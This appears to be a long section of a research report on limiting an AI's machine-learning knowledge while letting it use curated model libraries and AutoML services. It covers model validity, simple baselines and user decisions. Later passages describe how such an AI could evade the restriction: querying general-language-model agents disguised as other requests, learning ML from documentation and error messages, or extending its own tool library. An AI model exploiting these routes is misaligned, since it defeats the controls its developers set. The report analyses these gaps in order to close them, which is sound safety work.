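A restricted AI that needs the shape of a protein can call AlphaFold 2 instead of searching for a network design. Scientists have trained thousands of such models, mostly in biology, and several groups now collect them in libraries. Using a library takes less ML knowledge than AutoML or architecture search, because other people have already designed and trained the models. The AI still has to decide which model to call and whether to believe the answer.

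### From catalogue entry to prediction

Using a library takes three steps and an optional fourth:

1. The AI reads the catalogue entries, which list what each model predicts, the inputs it accepts and the form of its output. For a toxicity model, the input might be a molecule written as a string of letters, and the output a probability of liver damage. A complete entry also states the model's *domain of validity*, meaning the kinds of input for which there is evidence that its predictions are accurate, such as organic molecules of a drug's usual size.
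2. The AI selects a model, usually by describing what it needs to a search program that returns the closest entries.
3. The AI sends its data and gets a prediction back.
4. If the AI has measurements of its own, it can ask the service to adapt the model by continuing its training for a short time on the new data.

*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large library of this kind, built mainly at Harvard. Each entry has a name, a description, a list of inputs with their types, and the structure of the output. There is no separate field for the domain of validity, so the caller learns it only if it is in the description. The search program matches requests to descriptions by keywords, by similarity of meaning, or by having a language model read them. None of these methods uses the model's accuracy. When the AI makes the call, the software checks that the input has the right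 type, so any correctly written molecule passes, however unlike the training data it is.

The model often runs on someone else's computers. *Koina* (2025), for example, describes a network of servers across Europe that run protein analysis models in response to ordinary web requests. This suits a restricted AI because it receives only the models' predictions, not their parameters.

### What the libraries contain and how people check them

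ToolUniverse had 2,777 tools in July 2026, but only 89, about 3%, were machine learning models. Most of the rest look up records in databases. Biomni, an AI research assistant for biology, has a smaller set of 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, according to Stanford University (2026). *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni's makers had a language model extract the tools used in 2,500 recent papers, then filtered the list by hand.

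Two other libraries focus on trained models. *The Kipoi repository accelerates community exchange and reuse of predictive models* (Avsec, Kreuzhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 2,000 genomics models in Kipoi, but they came from only 22 studies, or about 90 models per study, so the total overstates their variety. *BioImage Model Zoo* (Ouyang, Beuttenmueller and colleagues, 2022) introduces a microscopy library of the same name, which gives every model a nickname such as "chatty-frog".

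| Library | Subject | How people check an entry |
|---|---|---|
| ToolUniverse | mostly biology and medicine | automated tests, then review by a human expert |
| Biomni | biology | people filtered a list that a language model had drawn up |
| Kipoi | genomics | software runs every model nightly on test data |
| BioImage Model Zoo | microscopy | the model must reproduce a sample output, then a curator approves it |

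These checks mostly establish that the library's copy of a model behaves like the original. In ToolUniverse, if a model comes from a peer-reviewed paper, the reviewer confirms that the copy reproduces the published behaviour on reference inputs and relies on the paper for the rest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the platform "orchestrates rather than certifies".

They also tested how well AI agents use ToolUniverse by giving 130 questions from a biology benchmark to two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other on GPT-5.5, with and without the library. On questions that required a database lookup, the library raised accuracy from 57% to 78% for the first agent and from 81% to 93% for the second. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, both agents scored above 90% without the library and gained about five percentage points with it. Biomni had scored 74%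 and 82% on the same two sets of questions.

So an agent can find the right database among thousands of entries. But the questions had definite answers and did not test whether an agent picks the better of two predictive models. Both agents also had ordinary knowledge of machine learning, which a restricted AI would lack. Zulueta-Coarasa reports in *The AI4Life Model Evaluation Platform* that even human users of the BioImage Model Zoo can struggle to identify the model that best matches their data.

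Avsec and colleagues recommend testing the candidates on data relevant to the application. They tested five models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, using a chromosome that none had trained on. The more complex models consistently beat the simpler ones. A service could run this test for the restricted AI, which would supply some cases with known answers and receive a ranking of the models.

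### Using a model inside its domain

A pretrained model is easiest to use on inputs that resemble its training data. One model in the BioImage Model Zoo outlines cell nuclei in tissue stained with H&E, the standard pink and purple dyes. Its makers trained it on two collections of such images, and Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to a third. The user has to know which stain is in the image and what a nucleus looks like, and a restricted AI that knows biology would know both.

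### Using a model outside its domain

A trained network gives an answer for any input of the right shape, much as a chemist's calibration line does for any reading. If she measured standards between 1 and 5 milligrams per litre, the line will still convert a very strong reading into 12 milligrams per litre, although the instrument may no longer respond in proportion there. She doesn't trust that number because she knows where her standards stop, so she dilutes the sample and measures again.

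A restricted AI would understand this from chemistry, but to apply the idea to a library model it must know what training data served as the standards. That data may consist of a million molecules, each with hundreds of properties, so no single scale shows whether a new molecule falls outside its range. The model's output may not reveal the problem either, because a predicted 99% probability of liver damage looks the same whether the training data included a thousand similar molecules or none.

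Errors are easier to spot when a model's output is an image. Ouyang and colleagues took a model that finds cell boundaries in the ovules of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant commonly used in laboratory research, and applied it to leaves of the same plant. The output was very noisy, and a biologist could see that it was wrong. Some models also output a confidence score. In one of Gao and colleagues' case studies, an agent requested AlphaFold's structure for a protein called BLM, and the average confidence was only 60.5 out of 100. The agent then looked for experimentally measured structures and based its conclusions on those.

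In the same case study, the agent ran a toxicity model on ML216, a compound that blocks BLM, and got a score of 0.99 for liver damage. It then tried five similar compounds, which all scored between 0.987 and 0.992. Gao and colleagues suggest that the compounds' shared core may be toxic, but say that only laboratory data could confirm it. However, the model would also give these scores if it rated nearly every compound of this general type as dangerous. An AI could test this without any ML knowledge by running the model on a few chemically similar drugs known to be safe for the liver.

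For numerical predictions, the better protection is for the service itself to check whether each input falls within the model's domain. It could store the training inputs, measure each new input's distance from its nearest neighbours among them, and return a warning or no answer if that distance is too large. Chemists already have standard measures of similarity between molecules. The OECD's 2004 principles for the regulatory use of computer models that predict chemical properties also include a defined domain of applicability.

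### Adapting a model

Ouyang and colleagues adapted the ovule model to leaves by correcting its noisy output with an interactive program and continuing its training on the corrected images. The resulting model worked better on leaves.

Avsec and colleagues measured the benefit in a larger experiment. The task was to predict which stretches of DNA are open, meaning that proteins can reach them, which varies between tissues. They trained one network on 421 tissues and cell lines, copied it for each of ten others, and retrained only the last two layers. Compared with training from scratch, this raised accuracy on a standard measure by 15% on average and cut training time from more than a day to about 7 hours. The earlier layers had learned patterns in DNA that are common to all tissues.

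Adaptation requires more from the caller than the other two cases. Someone has to supply correct answers, hold some of them back for testing, choose which layers to retrain and decide when to stop, though a fixed pipeline can make the last two decisions. Adaptation also means the service is again training a network on data the AI chooses, which the rest of the library avoids.

### Seven models that lost to simple arithmetic

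A model's stated domain can be wrong. The clearest example comes from attempts to predict how a cell responds when researchers change the activity of one or two of its genes. Such predictions would tell biologists which experiments are worth doing. Some of the best-known models for this are foundation models trained on data from millions of single cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. They first used data from an experiment in which other researchers had boosted 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models further on all the single boosts and half of the pairs, used them to predict the effects of the other half, and repeated this with five random splits.

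For comparison, they used a rule that involves no learning. For genes A and B, it adds the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_\varnothing,$$

where $y_\varnothing$ is the activity of some third gene in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after each single boost. If these are 5.0, 6.0 and 5.5, the rule predicts 6.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

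The additive rule can't predict surprises, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Finding these is the main reason to use a complex model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 possible ones, and no model detected them better than a second simple rule, which assumes that treatment doesn't change the cells.

The other test was to predict the effect of changing a gene that the model had never seen changed. The rules for comparison were to predict the average over all the changes in the training data, or to use a small linear model. None of the deep learning models that could do the task consistently beat these rules. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave nearly the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters changed. A caller might notice this after submitting 100 different genes, but not after submitting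 one, because a single answer would look plausible.

The comparison has limits. Three of the five foundation models were not designed for the task, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to add a final step to adapt them. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which the developers of one model had deliberately excluded from its training data. But they took the datasets from the publications that introduced three of the models, and they asked the models' developers to review the comparison code.

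Later results are mostly similar. Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer also beat the leading deep learning methods with a simple baseline (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025), and *Systema* (2025) found that averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) notes that several newer benchmarks identify measures on which foundation models perform better, and says "the jury is still out".

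### What a curator would have to check

The routine checks in the table would not have caught this, because the models run, reproduce their published outputs, and come from peer-reviewed papers that report good results. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), for example, reports that its model beat the alternatives. For single genes, these were another deep learning model, the no-change rule and a method based on a network of gene interactions, but not the average over the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that some of these published comparisons were easy to win. For instance, the linear baseline used by the developers of scGPT, one of the foundation models, appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

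A domain check based on distance would have missed it as well, because the pairs of genes in the test came from the same experiment as the training data. The curator would have to compare every model with the best simple rule for the same task, and could publish the result as a skill score,

$$S=1-\frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{simple}}},$$

where $E$ is the error on data held back from both. A model that halves the error of the simple rule scores 0.5, and a score of zero or less means that the caller should use the rule. The service could also return the simple rule's prediction alongside the model's, so that the AI sees both.

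The other test is to submit many different inputs and check whether the predictions vary about as much as the measurements do. This would have immediately identified the worst models in the gene experiments.

The score has to be specific to a task, because the same model might predict effect sizes poorly and still be useful for ranking genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* recommends choosing the measure to fit the intended application. A catalogue that gave each model a single grade would therefore mislead the caller again.

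Something similar already exists for microscopy. The evaluation platform that Zulueta-Coarasa describes runs models from the BioImage Model Zoo on many public datasets and shows the results side by side, so a biologist can look for a dataset like her own and see which model did best on it. Some datasets have no correct answers to score against, so she has to judge those results by eye.

These checks take expert time and a lot of computation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to cap the extra training at three days per run. But the curator would do the work once for each model and task, and every later call would use the result.

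### Questions without a model

A library can hold only models that somebody had a reason and the data to train. One model may answer many new questions of a familiar kind, as AlphaFold does for proteins that nobody has studied. But if a laboratory invents a way to measure the stiffness of a cell's nucleus, no library will have a model that predicts it, because the data didn't exist until then. Biomni's tools come from published papers, so its collection will always lag behind the newest methods.

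Coverage is also uneven. Gao and colleagues sort ToolUniverse into 20 areas, with 474 tools for drugs and pharmacology but only 120 for Earth science, space, ecology and social science combined. Materials science is not one of the areas, so the materials scientist who wanted to predict band gaps would find little there.

Combining models fills some of the gaps. To identify harmful mutations near the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA, Avsec and colleagues combined four existing models, each covering a different part of that process, with a measure of how little the DNA has changed during evolution. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that a restricted AI would probably know. Adapting a model fills other gaps, provided that the model was originally trained on similar data. In the gene experiments, pretraining foundation models on general collections of cells helped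 only slightly, whereas pretraining a simple linear model on gene changes in another type of cell helped consistently.

For a truly new question, the AI would have to fall back on a tool that learns from the data at hand, such as TabPFN or an architecture search. This gap matters more in research than in routine work, because new questions are a large part of why anyone would want a scientific AI.

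### Who adds to the catalogue

Anyone may submit a model to the BioImage Model Zoo, and a curator decides whether to accept it. Partner organisations may add entries without this approval. This arrangement is reasonable for human scientists, but it would let people outside the operator's control decide which models a restricted AI can call. The operator would do better to copy a fixed version of the library and review additions separately.

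New entries also arrive slowly. The European Union's funding for the project behind the BioImage Model Zoo ended in August 2025, and a group of research institutes now runs it, according to Dörr and Serrano-Solano in *What's next for AI4Life?* A broader repository of life science models held only "a small set" in September 2025, as *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025* reports.

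Gao and colleagues have a faster way to add tools. A group of language models writes a new tool from a plain-language description, then tests and improves it until it scores well enough. A human expert must approve the result before it enters the catalogue. If a restricted AI used this method, the drafts would be a problem even before approval, because the AI could describe a program that trains a neural network and might get to read the code. ToolUniverse also has a tool that adds everything on an outside server to the catalogue, given the server's address. An operator would have to remove both features, since either would let the AI extend its own library.

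### Whether to include general language models

ToolUniverse includes 45 agents that run on general language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Their tasks include proposing hypotheses, reviewing medical literature and checking code. A restricted AI with access to these agents could get most of the knowledge its developers withheld by asking them for it.

Fixing the agent's instructions in advance would not solve this. The literature reviewer, for example, accepts a block of text to summarise, so the AI could paste in a question about training neural networks instead of abstracts. A filter on the requests might catch obvious attempts, but probably not those phrased as statistics or physics questions. It would be safer to leave these agents out, and little would be lost, since the restricted AI is presumably a capable language model that can summarise medical papers without help.

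However, a ban on every tool described as a language model would needlessly exclude ESM Cambrian, which is also in ToolUniverse. It is a language model of proteins, trained on amino acid sequences, and can't explain anything in English. A better rule is to judge tools by what they can return. Numbers, protein sequences and outlines of cells are fairly safe in this respect, but free text from a system trained on internet text is not. The rule also covers the literature databases in the catalogue, which would return machine learning papers unless the operator filtered the results.

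## What a user without machine learning expertise still has to decide

Premise 3 is that a user without ML knowledge can use automated tools well. A library call or a two-line AutoML request leaves little room for coding mistakes, but the user still chooses the data, the quantity to predict and how to check the answer. *Evaluation of large language model-driven AutoML in data and model management* (2025) notes that users of commercial AutoML platforms still need a basic understanding of ML concepts. Much of the evidence on how people manage without that understanding involves doctors.

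### Doctors who built their own image classifiers

*Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test. Two physicians with no deep learning experience spent ten hours studying basic programming, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. They then gave five public image collections to Google Cloud AutoML, which searched for a network architecture and trained it. The images were photographs and scans of the retina, photographs of skin lesions, and chest X-rays of children and adults.

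On tasks with two possible answers, the models found 73% to 97% of the diseased cases. They scored 0.87 to 1.00 on AUPRC, a measure that is high when a model finds most of the diseased cases with few false alarms. Tasks with several possible diagnoses were harder, and AUPRC across all five models ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. Faes and colleagues judged four of the five models comparable to the best published algorithms.

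The researchers then tested the skin model on a separate collection from Edinburgh. The model found 49% of the cases it was looking for, only 52% of its positive predictions were correct, and its AUPRC was 0.47. They could not test every model on outside data and warned that their other results might be too optimistic. In an accompanying editorial quoted by Health Imaging, Tom Pollard of MIT and colleagues cautioned that "a reliance on simple performance metrics alone" hides other aspects of how a model was developed.

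Later results are mixed. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a model that clinicians without coding experience trained to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the same source as the training photographs, 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, and about 69% on eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina. But *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* (2022) reports that models built by clicking icons matched or beat conventionally built ones and performed consistently on several outside test sets.

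The most direct comparison with an expert is *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* (2024). An eye doctor in training built models with a code-free tool, and a postdoctoral researcher in AI designed models by hand, both using the same 1,173 retinal scans. On videos, the doctor's model was less accurate than the researcher's (94.1% against 96.7%) but had a higher AUPRC (0.984 against 0.901). Because only one person used each method, the results may reflect differences between the two people as much as between the methods.

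*Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (2026), a review of AutoML for predicting diabetes, reports that most of the studies it covered used past records from a single centre, with little validation elsewhere.

In the imaging studies, people had already labelled the images, and the question was usually which disease, if any, each one showed. Hong, Castelo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating Exploratory Model Building Process with AutoML Systems*, left more decisions to the user. They recruited 41 people, mostly social science students, with little or no ML knowledge, and gave each of them 45 minutes of training on one of three AutoML programs. The participants then had to predict how state legislators voted on an immigration policy and how high incarceration rates were in US states.

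Most participants worked through the steps in order and seldom went back to improve a model. They gave low ratings to the screens for comparing and explaining models. Some struggled even with the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model mistakes one category for another. Hong and colleagues chose not to record the models' accuracy, partly because participants could choose different measures of it. The study therefore doesn't answer the question behind premise 3, although its participants were the right users to test.

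### Seven decisions

A caller with a fixed pipeline still has to make at least seven decisions. The solubility example, with 5,000 measured compounds and 200,000 untested ones, involves all of them:

| Decision | In the solubility example | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | solubility in pure water or in blood | chemistry |
| Which data count | whether to merge two laboratories' measurements | chemistry |
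| How to represent the inputs | descriptors, or the molecule's structure | chemistry for descriptors, ML knowledge for raw structures |
| Which error matters | missing a soluble compound, or testing an insoluble one | the purpose of the work, and some probability |
| How to split the data | at random, or by chemical family | statistics, and how the AI will use the predictions |
| When to distrust the result | whether a good score is real | mostly statistics |
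| What to try after a failure | more measurements, or a different kind of model | chemistry for the measurements, ML knowledge for the model |

### What to predict and which data to use

An acid dissolves better in less acidic water because more of its molecules carry a charge. If half of its molecules are charged at pH 5.4, its solubility at the pH of blood, 7.4, is about 100 times that of its uncharged form. A model trained on the wrong one of these two solubilities could have an excellent validation score and still mislead a drug designer. A restricted AI that knows chemistry would see the difference, but a machine learning engineer might not.

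Choosing the data also depends on knowing how the laboratory works. Suppose one column records how much each sample was diluted. Technicians dilute a sample more when a lot of the compound has dissolved, so this column nearly reveals the answer, and the model will rely on it. But the 200,000 untested compounds have no dilution value. Machine learning engineers call this *leakage*. A chemist who has never heard the word could still ask, for each column, whether she would know its value before doing the experiment.

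### How to represent molecules and sequences

Most pipelines for tables need numbers or categories in each column. If the AI puts a molecule's written formula or a stretch of DNA in a column, every row may have a different value, and the pipeline can learn little from it.

A user can represent DNA as 64 columns by counting how often each three-letter sequence occurs. This discards the positions of the sequences, which can determine whether a gene is active. The user can instead give every position its own columns, but then a pattern that shifts by one letter appears in different columns, and a decision tree has to learn it again at each position. A convolution detects the pattern wherever it occurs. To choose well, the user has to know what each kind of model can detect, which is machine learning knowledge.

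The service could make this choice for the AI. The AI would declare that a column contains DNA or protein sequences, and the service would use a pretrained model to turn each sequence into a list of numbers. This works for the kinds of data the service's makers anticipated.

### Which error matters

*Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026) shows that a good overall score can hide an important failure. The model's average precision was 0.987 out of 1 and it classified 97% of the healthy bones correctly, but it missed about 23% of the fractures. A hospital would probably accept many more false alarms to miss fewer fractures.

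Choosing the trade-off takes a little probability theory. If a missed fracture costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the doctor should treat an image as a possible fracture whenever its probability $p$ satisfies

$$p\,c_m>(1-p)\,c_f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}.$$

If missing a fracture is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the user should call the patient back whenever the predicted probability of a fracture is above 5%. With a cut-off of 50%, which is a common default, the user would miss the fractures that the model rated at 30%.

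The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the images rated at 30% show fractures. A weather forecaster would know how to check this by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

Experts also make mistakes when evaluating models. In *AutoDS* (2021), seven of the data scientists who built models by hand reported either the wrong measure or the score on their training data. An automated tool avoids the second mistake if it always calculates the score on data held back from training.

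### Splitting the data when the compounds come from a new family

*Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* (Jungo and Hewer, 2023) tested code-free services from Google and Microsoft on images of brain tissue. One experiment sorted 500 images of a single type of tumour, from 51 patients, by whether the hospital's case number was even or odd. The number has nothing to do with the tumour, so no model should do better than chance, but Google's service reported 80.8% and Microsoft's 78%.

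When Jungo and Hewer tested the models on images from new patients, Google's was right on 82% of the odd cases and 34% of the even ones, an average of 58%. Microsoft's averaged 47%. Jungo and Hewer concluded that the models' true accuracy was at chance level.

The likely reason is that each patient had about ten images, and the services tested on patients whose other images they had trained on. A model that recognises a patient's tissue can then predict whether the number is even. In another control, both groups contained different images of the same patients, so recognising the patient didn't help, and the reported scores fell to about 45%. People without ML expertise can avoid the problem by keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (2026) reports that clinicians with little coding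 experience chose services that let them do this.

Chemical families can make a score misleading in the same way. Suppose the 5,000 compounds fall into 50 families of 100. The families' average solubilities have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, and solubilities within each family have a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose also that a model has only learned to recognise a compound's family and return that family's average. If the service splits the compounds at random into eight folds, every test compound has about 87 relatives in the training data, and the model's typical error is about 0.6, or a factor of four.

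The AI then asks about a 51st family. The model has no average for it, and the best it can do is return the average of all the compounds. Its typical error is now

$$\sqrt{1.0^2+0.6^2}\approx1.17,$$

a factor of 15. The validation score is still 0.6, and nothing in the output warns the AI. If the service had left out whole families instead, the score would have been about 1.17.

A better model would have learned some chemistry that applies to other families, and its error on the new family would be between 0.6 and 1.17. But a random split can give both models the same score, so the service might choose the one that has learned nothing useful.

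It doesn't take ML knowledge to see that related samples aren't independent. Ecologists call it *pseudoreplication* when someone counts ten leaves from one tree as ten independent samples, and a restricted AI trained on ecology would know why that is wrong. It would need to recognise the same mistake in a table of compounds, and the service would need an option to split the data by family. If the 200,000 untested compounds include both old and new families, the AI should ask for scores from both a random split and a split by family.

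### When to distrust a result and what to try next

The even-and-odd experiment is a *negative control*, a test in which there should be nothing to find. Experimental scientists often use such controls, so a restricted AI could probably design one for the service. For example, it could give each family a random label, 0 or 1, and ask for a model that predicts the label. Accuracy would be around 50% with a proper split. Accuracy near 100% would mean that the split put relatives of the test compounds in the training data.

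The model's own confidence is a poorer guide to whether its prediction is correct. When Jungo and Hewer trained automated machine learning services to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, the services misclassified few images, but their average certainty on those images was 79% to 92%.

Some weaknesses depend on the kind of model. A random forest, for example, can't predict values beyond the range in its training data. An AI that has never heard of random forests could still discover this by leaving the most soluble tenth of the compounds out of the training data and checking the predictions for them. Tests like this replace a fair amount of machine learning knowledge, but the AI must first think of the right one.

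Machine learning knowledge probably matters most after a failure. If the error on new families is 1.17, the cause might be too little data, poor descriptors, noisy measurements or the wrong kind of model. The AI could test the first three with ordinary scientific methods. It could train on half the data to see how much the error grows, try other descriptors, and check how closely two laboratories agree on the same compound. That agreement matters because no model can be expected to predict one laboratory's result better than another laboratory does.

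Measuring ten compounds from the new family would also let the model estimate that family's average, reducing the typical error to about $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2/10}\approx0.63$. Jungo and Hewer made a similar repair when a model labelled liver tissue as lung whenever the image contained a lot of empty space. They added a few images of liver with empty space, and the error stopped.

If the AI rules out all of these, it may suspect that the kind of model is the problem, but it can't choose a replacement and would have to ask an engineer.

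### How a restricted AI differs from a human novice

The doctors and students in these studies are imperfect stand-ins for a restricted AI. It would know much more statistics than most of them, could read the whole manual, and would not have a two-hour limit. It could run 50 negative controls overnight with little effort. It might therefore not share the participants' habit of moving straight through the program without going back to improve a model.

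But human novices can learn or get help. The two physicians had ten hours of study, and others can ask an engineer. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* (2026), ChatGPT wrote an entire pipeline for predicting deaths after hip fractures, and the researchers ran the code unchanged. A restricted AI can't have any of this help. The filter might also remove warnings the AI needs, since much of the advice about leakage and splitting appears in ML textbooks. Its developers would have to keep the statistical versions of that advice, such as warnings about pseudoreplication, and write the service's manual in those terms.

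An AI's speed could also be a problem. Luck made the best of 81 candidates look better than it was, and this effect grows with the number of tries. With the same chance variation, an AI that sent 10,000 requests and kept the best score would get an error of about 0.62 from models whose true error is 0.70. The service would therefore have to reveal the score on its held-back compounds only once, at the end. This would protect the AI from being misled even if it didn't understand why its favourite model looked so good.

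### Simple models on 36 published tasks

The skill a caller needs also depends on how complicated the models have to be. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested this on 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a deep learning method. The tasks cover eight scientific fields and include predicting the strength of composite materials, the binding of drugs to proteins, and finger forces from recordings of nerve signals.

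Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's general-purpose model, built a competitor for each method. It made five separate attempts at each task, and Ellington and colleagues took the median. In each attempt, it wrote one program that could run once, for at most 30 minutes, on four processor cores, without a graphics chip, internet access or pretrained models.

They scored each attempt by how much of the published method's advantage it recovered:

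$$\mathrm{SBS}=\frac{M_{\text{simple}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}}-M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where SBS stands for *simple baseline strength*. $M_{\text{simple}}$ is the score of Claude's model, $M_{\text{deep}}$ is the published score, and $M_{\text{trivial}}$ is the score of a rule that needs no fitting, such as always predicting the average. One task was to predict solubility in organic solvents. The trivial rule had an error of 1.10 and the published network 0.95, so a simple model with an error of 0.98 would score $(0.98-1.10)/(0.95-1.10)=0.8$, or 80%.

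The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the simple model matched or beat the published one. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming bugs. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

"Simple" is a loose description, because the instructions asked only for a reasonable baseline. Among the 157 programs that worked, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a software package for neural networks. Limits on time and hardware kept the models small.

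Six tasks had a median below 50%:

- the energy with which molecules stick to catalysts
- the energies of a fatty acid molecule in different shapes
- the energies of other molecules in different shapes
- the effect of mutations on gene activity
- where in the cell a protein ends up
- whether two strands of DNA bind

In all six tasks, Claude received raw sequences, structures written as strings, or atomic coordinates instead of columns of measurements. This fits the argument that a caller without ML knowledge will struggle with how to represent the data. But raw inputs can't be the whole explanation, since simple models did about as well as the published ones on some other tasks with the same kinds of input, such as predicting how RNA folds.

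Ellington and colleagues also varied the conditions on nine tasks, four of which were among the 36. With more computing time and more attempts, the mean score rose from 0.88 for a single attempt to 0.96 for five hours of repeated improvement. The difference was not statistically significant, and some runs also had access to documentation that stated the published score. If the gain is real, skill at improving a model after a weak first result helps, but much less than the first attempt does.

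Withholding information about the study lowered Claude's median score only slightly, from 0.88 with the whole article to 0.83 with only the abstract and 0.82 with neither. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered it to 0.62. With so few tasks, none of these drops was statistically significant, but a restricted AI might gain more from extra measurements than from reading about other people's models.

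The finger-force task was the exception. In the main experiment, the documentation included an instruction to build a separate model for each person and each direction of movement, and Claude scored 1.01. With the full article but without that instruction, it scored 0.15. Deciding how to frame the problem was therefore hard even for an AI with full ML knowledge. Someone who knows that electrodes sit differently in each person's muscles might have thought of separate models, although this is only one task.

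The validation scores were also unreliable. Claude calculated one for 153 of the successful attempts, and in 102 of them it was better than the test score. The correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.40. Validation scores were still useful for choosing among attempts, since picking the attempt with the best one for each task gave a mean of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the typical attempt and 0.93 for the best attempt.

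### What the 36 tasks leave open

The results suggest that simple models can do much of the prediction published in leading journals, which supports premise 2. They are weak evidence for premise 3, because Claude Opus 5 has full ML knowledge. It chose how to represent each input, picked the type of model and wrote the code, whereas a restricted AI would have to send the data to a fixed pipeline.

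The ban on pretrained models has the opposite effect. Ellington and colleagues excluded these models because they might have been trained on the test data, but a restricted AI with a curated library could use them, and they might help on tasks with raw sequences.

Other features of the study may have made the scores too high or too low. Claude may have seen some of the articles or datasets during its own training, and the documentation stated the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the published methods under the same conditions. Their sample includes only open-access studies with public data, and they tested only one AI.

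A model can also score well without being useful. If the solubility errors are on the usual logarithmic scale, predictions from a simple model that matched the published network would still typically be off by a factor of about nine.

### The experiment that would test premise 3

A direct test would use the same tasks, but change who makes the requests and what tool they use:

| Who makes the decisions | Tool |
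|---|---|
| nobody: the pipeline gets the data as supplied, with default settings | fixed pipeline |
| an AI without ML knowledge | the same pipeline |
| an otherwise identical AI with ML knowledge | the same pipeline |
| the AI with ML knowledge | its own code |

The difference in performance between the two AIs that use the pipeline would measure how much is lost by not knowing ML, and the difference between the last two rows would measure how much is lost by using a fixed pipeline. If the AI without ML knowledge did no better than the default settings, its scientific knowledge would not be helping it use the tool.

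The researchers should let the AIs choose the split and frame the problem, since those are the decisions being tested. They should test the models on new families, patients or laboratories, and ask each AI beforehand what error it expects. An AI that expects an error of 0.6 and gets 1.17 has failed in a more dangerous way than one that expects 1.17, even if their predictions are equally bad. The experiment would also need many tasks, because with nine tasks Ellington and colleagues could not statistically distinguish a mean of 0.88 from one of 0.96.

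No published study appears to have compared the accuracy that an expert and a novice get from the same AutoML tool. *A Neophyte With AutoML* (Bezrukavnikov and Linder, 2021) tested three tools on banking data from a competition, but only from the viewpoint of one person with little machine learning experience. A comparison on retinal scans included an expert and measured accuracy, but the expert and the novice used different tools.

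The main obstacle is that nobody seems to have trained an AI that lacks ML knowledge but is good enough at science to take part. Until someone does, people could stand in for it. The experiment by Hong and colleagues would need only a few changes. Researchers could recruit chemists who know statistics but not machine learning, add a group of machine learning engineers, and score everyone's final model on data that none of them had seen. They would also have to keep the chemists from consulting a chatbot.

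## Whether the AI can learn machine learning from the service

Premise 4 is that using the tools does not teach the AI machine learning. If the developers keep machine learning textbooks out of the AI's training data but the AI learns some of their contents from the service, the service is an *indirect channel*.

The worst leak would be the service's source code. AutoGluon is open-source, so if an operator installed it on the computer where the restricted AI runs its programs, the AI could read working code for every model the service offers. The service therefore has to run on a separate machine and answer requests over a network, as Koina's servers do.

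Even then, a typical service reveals a good deal:

- *Documentation and setting names.* A manual with entries for `learning_rate`, `dropout` and `num_layers` is an index to the subject, and the explanation beside each entry is a short lesson.
- *Rankings.* Many AutoML programs list every model they tried with its score. A few such lists show which kinds of model are worth trying.
- *Training curves.* A plot of the loss during training shows that the model improves in many small steps. If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the plot also shows when to stop.
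- *Error messages.* "Loss is not a number, try a smaller learning rate" names a fault and its cure.
- *The trained model.* Its file lists the layers in order, with their sizes and connections.

Seemingly harmless error messages convey skill, the kind of ML knowledge that self-improvement needs most and textbooks cover least. Engineers write these messages because other engineers kept getting stuck at the same point.

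Names alone probably teach less. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models health questions, the models could repeat the medical words in the question but almost always misused them. Those models were small, though, and could not test what a word referred to. An AI that can change a setting and see the result is better placed to learn what the setting's name means.

### Lampson's confinement problem

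Computer security has an old version of this problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to its owner. Lampson pointed out that a service can harm the customer by working badly or by leaking. Bad work produces wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no evidence. The same is true of the restricted AI, since an experiment will expose a bad band-gap prediction but won't show whether the AI has learned machine learning from the service.

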